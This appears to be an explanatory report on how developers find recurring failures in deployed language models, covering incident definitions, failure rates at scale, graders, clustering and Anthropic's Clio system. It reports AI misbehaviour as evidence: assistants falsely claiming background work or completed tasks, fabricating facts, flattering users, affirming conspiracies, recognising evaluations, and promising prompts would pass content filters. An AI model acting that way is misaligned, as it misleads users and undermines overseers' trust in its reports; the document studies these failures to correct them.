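# Detecting recurring failure patterns in deployed AI systems

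## What a failure pattern is and why single incidents do not show it

Detecting recurring failure patterns means finding out which mistakes an AI system makes repeatedly once people are using it, how often, and why. Most of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which reply to whatever a user types and can also search the web, run code or edit files. Developers test the models before release and keep learning about them afterwards from users' ratings and complaints, stored conversations and reports of harm. Much of that evidence reaches them one case at a time.

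Software companies monitored their products long before language models existed. But an ordinary program usually fails the same way whenever it gets the same input, so reproducing a crash is a big step toward fixing it. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so two people can ask the same question and one can get a good answer while the other gets a bad one. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the state of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), drawing on 87 papers and three workshops. They found broad agreement that someone has to monitor these systems after release, but the methods and vocabulary are still at an early stage.

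### Incidents and patterns

An *incident* is one occasion when a deployed system behaved wrongly or caused harm. A *failure pattern* is misbehaviour that recurs across users, conversations or products and has a common description or cause.

Official definitions of an incident tend to be narrower, because they require harm. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both as incidents, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also includes events that broke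 a policy. An assistant that invents a book title has probably not caused an incident in the OECD's sense, but anyone looking for patterns should still count it, because the same tendency to invent facts may produce a false drug dose for the next user.

These vocabularies also include terms similar to "failure pattern". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of policy, which includes weaknesses that a researcher has found but no user has yet encountered. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of alleged harms, call a new incident a "variant" when it involves the same system as a known one, with substantially similar causes and harms. A variant is the closest to a failure pattern, but identifying one requires the editors to know the causes, which are usually learned last. The editors also record incidents separately from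 reports, because several reports may describe one event.

### Three questions about a failure

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT promised to keep working on a task in the background and gave delivery times it had no way to meet. The user waited for hours, growing more frustrated. ChatGPT then contradicted its own progress reports and admitted that it could not do the work.

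A reviewer can tell from the stored conversation whether the failure happened, because the contradiction is in the text. Other cases are harder. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. The assistant relied on stale web pages, named the wrong earthquake, and then insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. A reviewer has to know something about the earthquake to know that the assistant was wrong.

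Does it recur? No amount of rereading one conversation will answer this. Someone has to go to *production traffic*, the conversations and tasks that real users run on a released system, and count. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did so for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They measured claims of background work in 8.3 of every 100,000 assistant turns from GPT-5.4, or about one in 12,000, against 16 per 100,000 from the earlier GPT-5.2. (A *turn* is one message in a conversation, and an assistant turn is a message that the model wrote.)

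The figures alone don't show what causes the pattern or why its rate halved between the two models. The model may have picked up the phrase from office correspondence, where people do promise things by Friday, or training may have favoured answers that sounded obliging. These are guesses, and each would call for a different fix.

Sending the same message again can be a misleading test for recurrence, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour, and they find many queries for which this chance is below 1% but not zero. If it is one in 200, a developer who repeats the query twenty times will see nothing wrong about nine times out of ten, and may conclude that the user was mistaken.

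Some patterns occur without any single turn being faulty. Sheahan describes an assistant that ended eight turns in a row with the same offer to do the obvious next thing, though each offer was unobjectionable by itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an increase in goblin metaphors across several versions of the company's models, which no one could have noticed from a single conversation.

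### The machinery

People cannot read enough conversations to count rare failures by hand, so developers use a *grader* (some researchers call it an AI judge). A grader is a language model that is given a conversation and a developer's description of a failure, and judges whether the response shows that failure. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and had each grader label only the last assistant turn. Their rates therefore measure how often the grader flagged a turn, including any it flagged wrongly. If a grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 faultless turns, it would produce about ten false cases per 100,000, more than the whole measured rate for claims of background work.

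A grader needs a description to work from, so for failures that nobody has yet described, developers can begin by grouping texts by meaning. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. "The report never came" and "still waiting for the file it promised" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close. A *cluster* is a group of texts whose embeddings lie close together. A person or another model then reads a sample from the cluster and tries to say what its members have in common. They may share only a topic. For example, fifty complaints can form a cluster because they all concern tax returns, even though the model went wrong differently in each case.

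Failure patterns can often be traced to training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and developers then shape its behaviour. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train it to imitate chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many responses, each response receives a score called a *reward signal*, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Both methods can teach more than the developer intends. For example, a score meant to encourage a playful tone also encourages any phrases that happen to accompany it, and OpenAI found that a habit learned this way can spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs can then entrench the habit. Scores that depend on users' approval can also teach a model to flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025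 because of flattery.

### The arithmetic of scale

The expected number of cases is the failure rate multiplied by the number of turns. At one failure in 100,000 turns, a service that handles a billion turns a day produces 10,000 cases a day, or more than three and a half million a year. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion user messages a day. With one reply to each message, the same failure rate would produce more than 25,000 cases a day. OpenAI counted over half a billion ChatGPT users at that time. By July 2026 it claimed more than a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

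A small test may not reveal failures that occur at the same rate. If a tester runs *n* independent prompts and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | Cases on a service with a billion turns a day | Cases at a company with 10,000 turns a day | Chance that a 1,000-prompt test shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 a day | 10 a day | 63% |
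| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 a day | 1 every 10 days | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 a day | 1 every 2.7 years | 0.01% |

A tester would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns. Some real prompts are more likely to cause a failure than others, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own failure probability *pᵢ*. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), which can be close to 1 over a large deployment even when every *pᵢ* is tiny.

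The table also shows why a vivid case is poor evidence of frequency. Suppose one affected user in a thousand posts a screenshot. On the largest service, a failure that occurs once in 10 million turns would still produce a post every ten days, while one that occurs once in 1,000 turns would produce a thousand posts a day. A reader who sees a single post cannot tell which rate produced it, so the screenshot proves little more than that the rate is above zero. Counting screenshots helps less than one might hope, because people post funny or alarming failures and ignore dull ones. In the traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 turns and produced disallowed extremist content in only 4.6, but the extremist content would be much more likely to make headlines.

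It may also be the more serious one. A failure rate doesn't measure severity, and a developer needs to know both to decide what to repair first.

### What testing before release misses

Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Tests of that size would miss rare failures even if their prompts perfectly represented real use.

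Test prompts are seldom a representative sample of real use, because developers often choose them for being difficult or provocative. Williams and colleagues show how poorly test results can match what happens in production. One of OpenAI's regular tests uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. On extremist content, it gave an unsafe rate of 0.0% for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In production, the rate for these models went from 0.1 per 100,000 turns to 2.0, then to 0.8, then to 4.6.

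Testers also have to think of a failure before they can write a test for it. They were unlikely to have predicted that GPT-5.1 would develop a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Sheahan calls such failures "unknown unknowns" and argues that some will appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100% of the test transcripts as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The tests are therefore easy to recognise, though this does not establish that the model behaves better when it recognises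 one. A developer who cannot rule that out has reason to look at real conversations as well.

Watching production traffic does not replace tests that deliberately provoke rare disasters, however. Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophic failure with a rate of one in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a sample of a million, and developers should find such failures before they occur in production.

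### Who can see what

The model developer has the widest view because it can see many customers' traffic at once, but that view has large gaps. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, they also used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models.

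A company that uses the model sees only its own traffic. At 10,000 turns a day, its staff would see a one-in-100,000 failure about every ten days, worded differently each time, and could reasonably think each was a fluke. The developer could recognise the pattern if its customers pooled what they saw, but Rao and colleagues report that developers do not know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor that use and share what they find. Privacy commitments can forbid the sharing. Some companies also cannot see all of their own use, because employees use personal accounts.

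The public sees only the failures that people post about or journalists cover. The OECD's incident monitor has gathered its cases from news outlets, and a participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage." People who report a failure directly have to find the right recipient, and Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not by default share reports with others the flaw may affect. Independent researchers see little more than the public does. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that the most informative evidence is often available only to the laboratories that built the models, because users' conversations are private. Outsiders can therefore prove that a failure exists much more easily than they can estimate how common it is, and most published rates come from companies measuring their own products.

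### Misbehaviour and misuse

This report is about misbehaviour by the model, not misuse by its users. Sheahan describes a case near the border between the two. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging another person for a gift card, a request typical of romance scams, and the assistant complied after advising against asking for money. If the user then used the message to deceive someone, OpenAI would treat that as human misuse under its Usage Policies and might act against the account. The model would also have broken the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, only if the user had revealed an intention to defraud.

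One conversation can contain both a user's harmful aim and a model failure. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user wanted help making a girl cry, and the assistant supplied step-by-step tactics. The aim was the user's, but the help was a model failure because, under the Model Spec, the model should avoid negativity toward individuals. Suspending the user's account would not stop the model from giving the same help to the next person who asks.

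### The order of the work

In practice developers often go back a step, for instance when the search for a cause shows that one pattern was really two. The usual order is this:

1. Collect signs of failure from ratings, complaints and conversations.
2. Analyse large numbers of conversations together, without exposing the people who wrote them.
3. Group similar failures, and describe each group precisely enough for a grader to recognise new cases.
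4. Estimate how often each pattern occurs, allowing for the grader's mistakes.
5. Trace the pattern to its cause in training data, reward signals or instructions, including any reward signal that users' own ratings helped to shape.
6. Change what caused it, and replay past conversations through the next model to see whether the failure has gone.
7. Measure again after release, and in later versions, to learn whether the repair lasted.
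8. Compare findings with those of other developers, whose models may share the fault.

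## Collecting signs of failure from ratings, complaints and conversations

Developers get signs of failure in five main ways. Users click a rating button or write in to complain, employees notice faults in their own use of the product, and people post about failures in public. Users also react within the conversation by rephrasing a request, correcting the answer or losing patience. In each case, someone has to notice the fault and decide to respond, so these signs are never a representative sample of failures.

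| Channel | Good at catching | Tends to miss | Over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Answers that strike the user as clearly good or bad | The reason for the rating, and faults the user likes | People willing to interrupt what they are doing |
| Complaints and support tickets | Faults that cost time, money or data | Small annoyances in casual use | Paying customers with work at stake |
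| Employee reports | Faults that take inside knowledge to describe | Faults that occur only in the public version | The developer's own engineers |
| Public posts | Sudden or striking changes | Dull failures and private matters | People with an audience |
| Reactions in the conversation | Misunderstandings, and errors the user can check | Errors the user believes | Persistent, experienced users |

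The entries for support tickets and public posts are mostly inference, since there is little published data on who writes them.

### Ratings

Users rate few of the responses they receive. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the programmers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. All 372 were professionals and fairly regular users, so the general public may behave differently.

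Even if users rated only 0.6% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, they would produce 15 million ratings a day. A bigger problem than the low rate is that developers cannot tell from a thumbs-down whether the answer was false, too long or merely unwelcome, and some bad answers get a thumbs-up.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, found a case of the second kind. They searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the assistant. Among conversations that users had rated, the ones with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. A team that looked for trouble among the thumbs-down would therefore come across fewer of them than if it had picked rated conversations at random. The share of rated conversations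 with this risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. Claude may have changed, or a different mix of people may have started rating it. (Developers also train models on ratings, which creates further trouble.)

### Complaints, employees and public posts

Users can explain what happened in a written complaint, but different users' explanations may not fit together. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms differed wildly depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic had made three unrelated changes that affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so anyone who treated the complaints as one pattern would have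 looked for a single cause that didn't exist. One change altered how much reasoning the model did by default. Another, made on April 16, added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. The instruction hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first had difficulty telling the reports apart from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its employees' use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the faults. Employees should be excellent reporters, because they know how the product should behave and can attach technical details that a customer would not think of. But some of Anthropic's staff were using internal test versions, and The Decoder reports that the company now wants more of them to use the exact build that customers get. That should help with faults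 in the software, although engineers will still use the product differently from customers such as schoolteachers or pensioners.

Public posts have an advantage over support tickets because other users can see them and reply that they have the same trouble. But they are poor evidence of when a fault began or ended. On April 14, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' anger over Claude's performance, four days after Anthropic had fixed one of the three faults and two days before it introduced the word limit. After such a story appears, people may also blame the reported decline for mistakes the model has always made.

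### What users type next

Most people who get a bad answer never report it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants about what they do instead. Many sent the request again, and when that failed they started a new conversation, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. One gave up if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Several of the five inexperienced participants had not known they could give feedback, and even experienced ones found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these behaviors are, but they suggest why so few users report problems through formal channels.

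Users' replies sometimes show whether an answer failed, and researchers call this implicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, distinguish four negative kinds: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing.

Estimates of how often users give feedback in their conversations vary widely. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a dataset in which 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, just under 4%. Liu and colleagues labelled conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free ChatGPT access in return for sharing them. In a second collection, from a site where people compare models, the figure was 43 of 74.

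These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Most WildChat conversations have no second message from the user, so they cannot contain such feedback. The 4% figure also relied on automatic detection, which can miss a lot. When Liu and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Their definition of feedback is also broad enough to count a request to label a chart's y-axis as negative feedback, though many people would call that the next step of the job.

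Emotional tone is a narrower signal. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of all turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings, and negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The researchers suggest this is because users often have to object to get a better answer but gain nothing from giving praise. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample. At first it often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers had another model separate out the user's own words. Even perfect labels would measure only the user's opinion, and the researchers note that a programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

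Praise can mislead in a worse way. In the collection from the comparison site, Liu and colleagues found users who praised a model for going along with a *jailbreak*, an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules.

A sincere criticism may also apply only to the user who makes it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, though the recipe was not wrong. The researchers had a model decide which pieces of negative feedback should apply to every user who asks the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should.

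They nevertheless argue that implicit feedback can be useful despite its noise. To test this, they planted errors in good answers. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then had two models revise the answers with and without a simulated user's criticism. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the errors without the criticism and 95.6% with it, while the smaller model went from 42.7% to 77.9%. They also took the pairs in which only the revision made with criticism had repaired the error, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions, this grader chose the repaired one just 54.6% of the time.

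On real conversations the grader did worse, choosing correctly in 34% of such cases. That figure is less reliable, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the user's complaint. But the result for planted errors alone shows that users can point out faults that a capable grader would miss, so developers lose useful information if they rely only on graders.

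### OpenAI's study of worsening sentiment

Sheahan used changes in users' mood to choose which conversations a grader should examine. A reasoning model searches stored ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened. It then checks whether the assistant did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes the passages that support its diagnosis. Models cluster and summarise these diagnoses to show which faults recur. Because the search starts from the user's reaction, nobody has to describe a failure in advance.

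One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but did not make clear whether it should remove certain cells or whole rows. The assistant assumed whole rows and supplied the code without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only the request and the answer could easily have approved the code, because the wrong assumption became apparent only in the user's next message.

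In another conversation, the assistant repeatedly guaranteed that the prompts it wrote would get past a content filter, but they kept failing. The user was frustrated at being blocked. The grader concluded that the assistant had given assurances about a system it did not control, which breaks the Model Spec's rule that the model should be open about what it knows and can do.

Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, so they are a better place to look than a random sample. Most violations could still be in other conversations, though. If one conversation in twenty deteriorates, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, a developer who reads only those will miss about nine-tenths of all violations. A grader may also be more inclined to find fault with the assistant after reading an upset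 user's messages.

As a check, Sheahan compared what the graders found for three models. GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o, so its faults were more likely to concern tone, but it made fewer untrue statements and dealt better with requests that broke OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. The differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and matched OpenAI's release notes and what people had said on social media.

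The agreement is reassuring because nobody had told the graders what to look for. But it only shows that the method can rediscover known differences, which is easier than finding new ones. Social media is also not a fully independent check, because people who complain online that a model has become cold are likely to show the same displeasure in their conversations with it.

Stronger models were more accurate graders. Sheahan had models score the severity of faults from 0 to 7 and compared their scores with human experts' labels. GPT-5 came closest, followed by o3 and then o1, an OpenAI reasoning model released about a year earlier. The ranking was the same on a measure that combines *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are real failures) and *recall* (the share of real failures that the grader finds). Letting a grader think for longer also helped, but less. Sheahan concludes that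 o1 was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

The ranking is probably sound, but the scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms a developer would face in practice. The evaluation set combined production conversations with deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and problems were far more common in it than in ordinary use. If a grader finds 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of faultless conversations, about 95% of its flags are correct when half of the conversations contain failures, but only about 15% are when one in a hundred does. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on faultless conversations.

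### Contented and silent users

Searching for worsening sentiment can also miss failures that don't upset the user. The graders caught the suspected gift-card scam partly by luck, because the user's pleas for money read like signs of distress, and they would probably have missed a calm scammer.

The conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied show the same problem on a larger scale. In some, Claude assured users that they were the targets of a conspiracy, with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users responded with more elaborate versions of the theory. Some went on to end relationships or send confrontational messages. Most of those who acted on such beliefs continued to express them, sometimes with gratitude, and did not express regret. Other users sent Claude-drafted messages to romantic partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, but people with such regrets may never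 return to the chat to mention them. The researchers therefore regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

Users stay silent about a failure much more often than they thank the AI for a bad answer. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They labeled 62,557 as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of it, while 12% were visible failures and 9% were mixed. A monitor that relied on complaints, corrections and negative sentiment would catch about one failure in eight, or one in five if it also caught all the mixed cases.

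The 79% figure is less reliable than it looks. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react in writing. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Their most common category is the "walkaway", where the user abruptly leaves without explanation, but satisfied users do this too. Two models agreed on 94% of the labels, but both worked from the same summary of earlier labels, so their agreement does not establish that the labels were right.

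The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

Half or more of failures go unremarked, and the share is higher among less skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sorted WildChat users by their skill with AI. Failures occurred in 24% of the least skilled users' conversations and 64% of the most skilled users', who attempted harder tasks. But only 12% of the least skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 59% of the most skilled users'. In 100 conversations from each group, a developer would see about 3 failures from the least skilled users and about 38 from the most skilled, a ratio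 of roughly thirteen to one, when the true ratio of failures is less than three to one. Some of the gap comes from how the study measured skill, since it counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill.

Visible failures were most over-represented in conversations about software development, where users can often run the code and see it break. Creative writing conversations had a disproportionate share of cases where the assistant pursued a different goal from the user's and neither mentioned it. A company that fixes what users complain about will therefore tend to improve its product for programmers first.

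Some failures are hidden even from experts. Williams and colleagues count a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true although its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that it is not. Users do not see the full chain of thought, so they cannot tell that a fact was fabricated in this sense. Fabrication was the most frequent of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers measured in GPT-5.4. Someone who asks for a sum and gets the right answer is also unlikely to notice that the model used its web browser as a calculator.

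### Conversations missing from the logs

Graders can look for failures that users overlook, but only in conversations that the developer can analyse. Williams and colleagues excluded opted-out users, Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API, employee traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with attached files, but only because their software could not yet process them. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the conversations that remained. The ways people use these products give some idea of what the excluded conversations contain, though this is partly guesswork.

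When users attach files, an assistant can make errors that don't arise with typed questions, such as misreading a spreadsheet column, inventing a contract clause or summarising a report after processing only its first pages. GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed its work in 259 of every 100,000 turns that had no attachments, and long documents might well raise that rate.

People may choose a Temporary Chat for things they do not want on record, such as an illness, an affair or thoughts of suicide. If the model handled self-harm badly more often in those chats, OpenAI's measured rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns would not show it. Lawyers, doctors and others who do confidential work have good reason to opt out of data use, so errors in specialised professional advice could be undercounted too.

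Companies that use the API write their own instructions for the model and often connect it to their own databases. A fault that arises from one such combination, such as a shop's assistant promising refunds the shop does not offer, will not occur in ChatGPT. In much API traffic, one program also sends the request and another uses the answer, so there is no person to rephrase the question or get annoyed. Searching this traffic for unhappy users would find nothing, even if OpenAI had full access to the logs.

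Coding agents can do more damage than chatbots because they change files and run commands. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues examined Codex separately, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work to simulate the next model, GPT-5.5. They report that it was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But OpenAI's staff are unusual users. They are much less likely than beginners to run an agent on the only copy of their files, or to believe it without checking when it reports that the tests passed.

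Logs can also overrepresent a single use of the system. In a larger edition of WildChat, Potts and Sudhof found more than 200,000 conversations that opened with the same instruction, to play a character named Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Their best guess is that someone was using the free service to run an online bot. Anyone who counted conversations without checking how many people produced them would mistake a failure triggered by that instruction for a widespread pattern.

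## Analysing conversations in aggregate while protecting privacy

Many failures never lead to a complaint, so developers need a way to study conversations in bulk. They cannot simply hand the conversations to analysts, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' plans. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of similar ones.

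### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose that Marta Ruiz, who owns a bakery in the village of Valdeflor, asks Claude in Spanish to scale up her almond cake recipe from 20 cakes to 300 for a hospital fundraiser. Claude multiplies every ingredient by 15 except the baking powder. Marta spots the mistake and complains, and Claude corrects it. (Marta and her village are invented.)

Anthropic draws the random sample that Clio analyses in one of two ways. It can sample conversations directly, so that long and short ones are equally likely to be chosen. Or it can sample individual replies and keep the latest sampled reply from each conversation, which favours long conversations. With the second method, Clio receives the transcript only up to the sampled reply. If that is Claude's first reply to Marta, her later complaint is missing and the conversation looks like a success. Analysts can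 also use a small model to filter the sample with a yes-or-no question, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections to keep only conversations related to US politics or voting.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, then extracts from each conversation a set of *facets*, attributes such as the user's request or the language. A program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns, without a model. For written facets, the prompt sets a limit of two sentences and excludes names, places and other proper nouns. Marta's request might become "scale a cake recipe for a large charity order", with Spanish as the language.

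The facet records what Marta wanted but not how well Claude did it. It doesn't mention the missing baking powder, so no later stage can recover the mistake. An analyst looking for failures has to ask a different question at this stage, such as whether the user had to correct the assistant.

Clio turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers and groups the embeddings using *k-means*. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Marta's summary should be grouped with other requests to resize recipes, whatever language people wrote in, because Haiku writes all the summaries in English. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

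Next, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum excludes clusters filled by one heavy user, such as a bot operator. Suppose Marta's cluster contains 140 conversations from 120 accounts and passes.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of at most ten words, such as "Adjust baking recipes for different batch sizes". Its prompt includes 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the description and name reflect what sets the cluster apart. The same model, with another prompt, then rates the text for privacy from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (entirely general). A description that mentioned a bakery in Valdeflor should score 1 or 2, and Clio would delete the cluster.

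Finally, Clio builds a hierarchy. Claude processes related clusters in batches of about 40, proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. These steps repeat until the top level is small enough to browse. An analyst could start at "Help with cooking and food", open the cluster on batch sizes and see what share of its conversations were in Spanish, but could not open Marta's conversation.

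Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for extracting facets. They assume conversations average 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a run on long coding sessions would cost more.

### How far to trust the clusters

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Raters judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. The model's main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. The researchers also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

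The researchers then tested Clio as a whole on conversations whose topics they already knew. Claude wrote 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad topics such as financial planning. Clio grouped the transcripts into small clusters and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which the researchers had supplied. It put 94% of the transcripts under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of transcripts about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing. The researchers attribute this partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such material, which made the test transcripts worse.

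This test was fairly easy, because each transcript had one intended topic and Claude both wrote and sorted the transcripts. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics. A more serious limitation for failure detection is that the test covered only sorting by topic. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the 2024 accuracy figures do not cover facets that judge Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state.

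If such a facet asks Claude to criticise the assistant's conduct in every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise in each one. The cluster descriptions can then exaggerate these criticisms further, so that agreeing with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy". Some of Clio's prompts encourage this exaggeration by telling the model to slightly prefer cluster names that clearly describe harm. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, and to use the clusters to identify kinds of problem, not to estimate how often they occur.

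Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditing model on data from 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. It gave almost all cluster descriptions a 5, the most private score, and none below 4. In a separate test, it had classified 98% of 1,237 descriptions correctly. But the researchers had made the private examples by adding fictional details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions, so the test does not show that the model would notice a person who is identifiable only from a combination of ordinary facts.

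### Mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic also uses *safety classifiers*, models that flag conversations that may break its usage rules. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes. They had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), and the researchers examined the clusters where they differed.

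Some of these clusters contained false positives. The classifiers flagged résumés that job seekers pasted in, possibly because of the personal details, as well as programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In other clusters the classifiers flagged too little. They often missed sexually explicit text when users asked to have it translated, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

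Some conversations in the cluster may have broken no rule, so the 31% is not the classifiers' recall. The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as the truth, though their agreement with human ratings was good but imperfect (a rank correlation of 0.84 on 200 conversations). Even so, the comparison is useful, because few people would have thought to test a safety classifier on Dungeons & Dragons. A developer could compare any two imperfect graders in this way to find the kinds of conversation on which at least one of them fails.

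### Clio since 2024

Researchers have since used Clio for much more than safety. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched Claude conversations to the tasks of different occupations. For many questions, analysing broad clusters gave similar results to analysing the conversations one by one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also used aggregate analysis to study 1.5 million Claude conversations.

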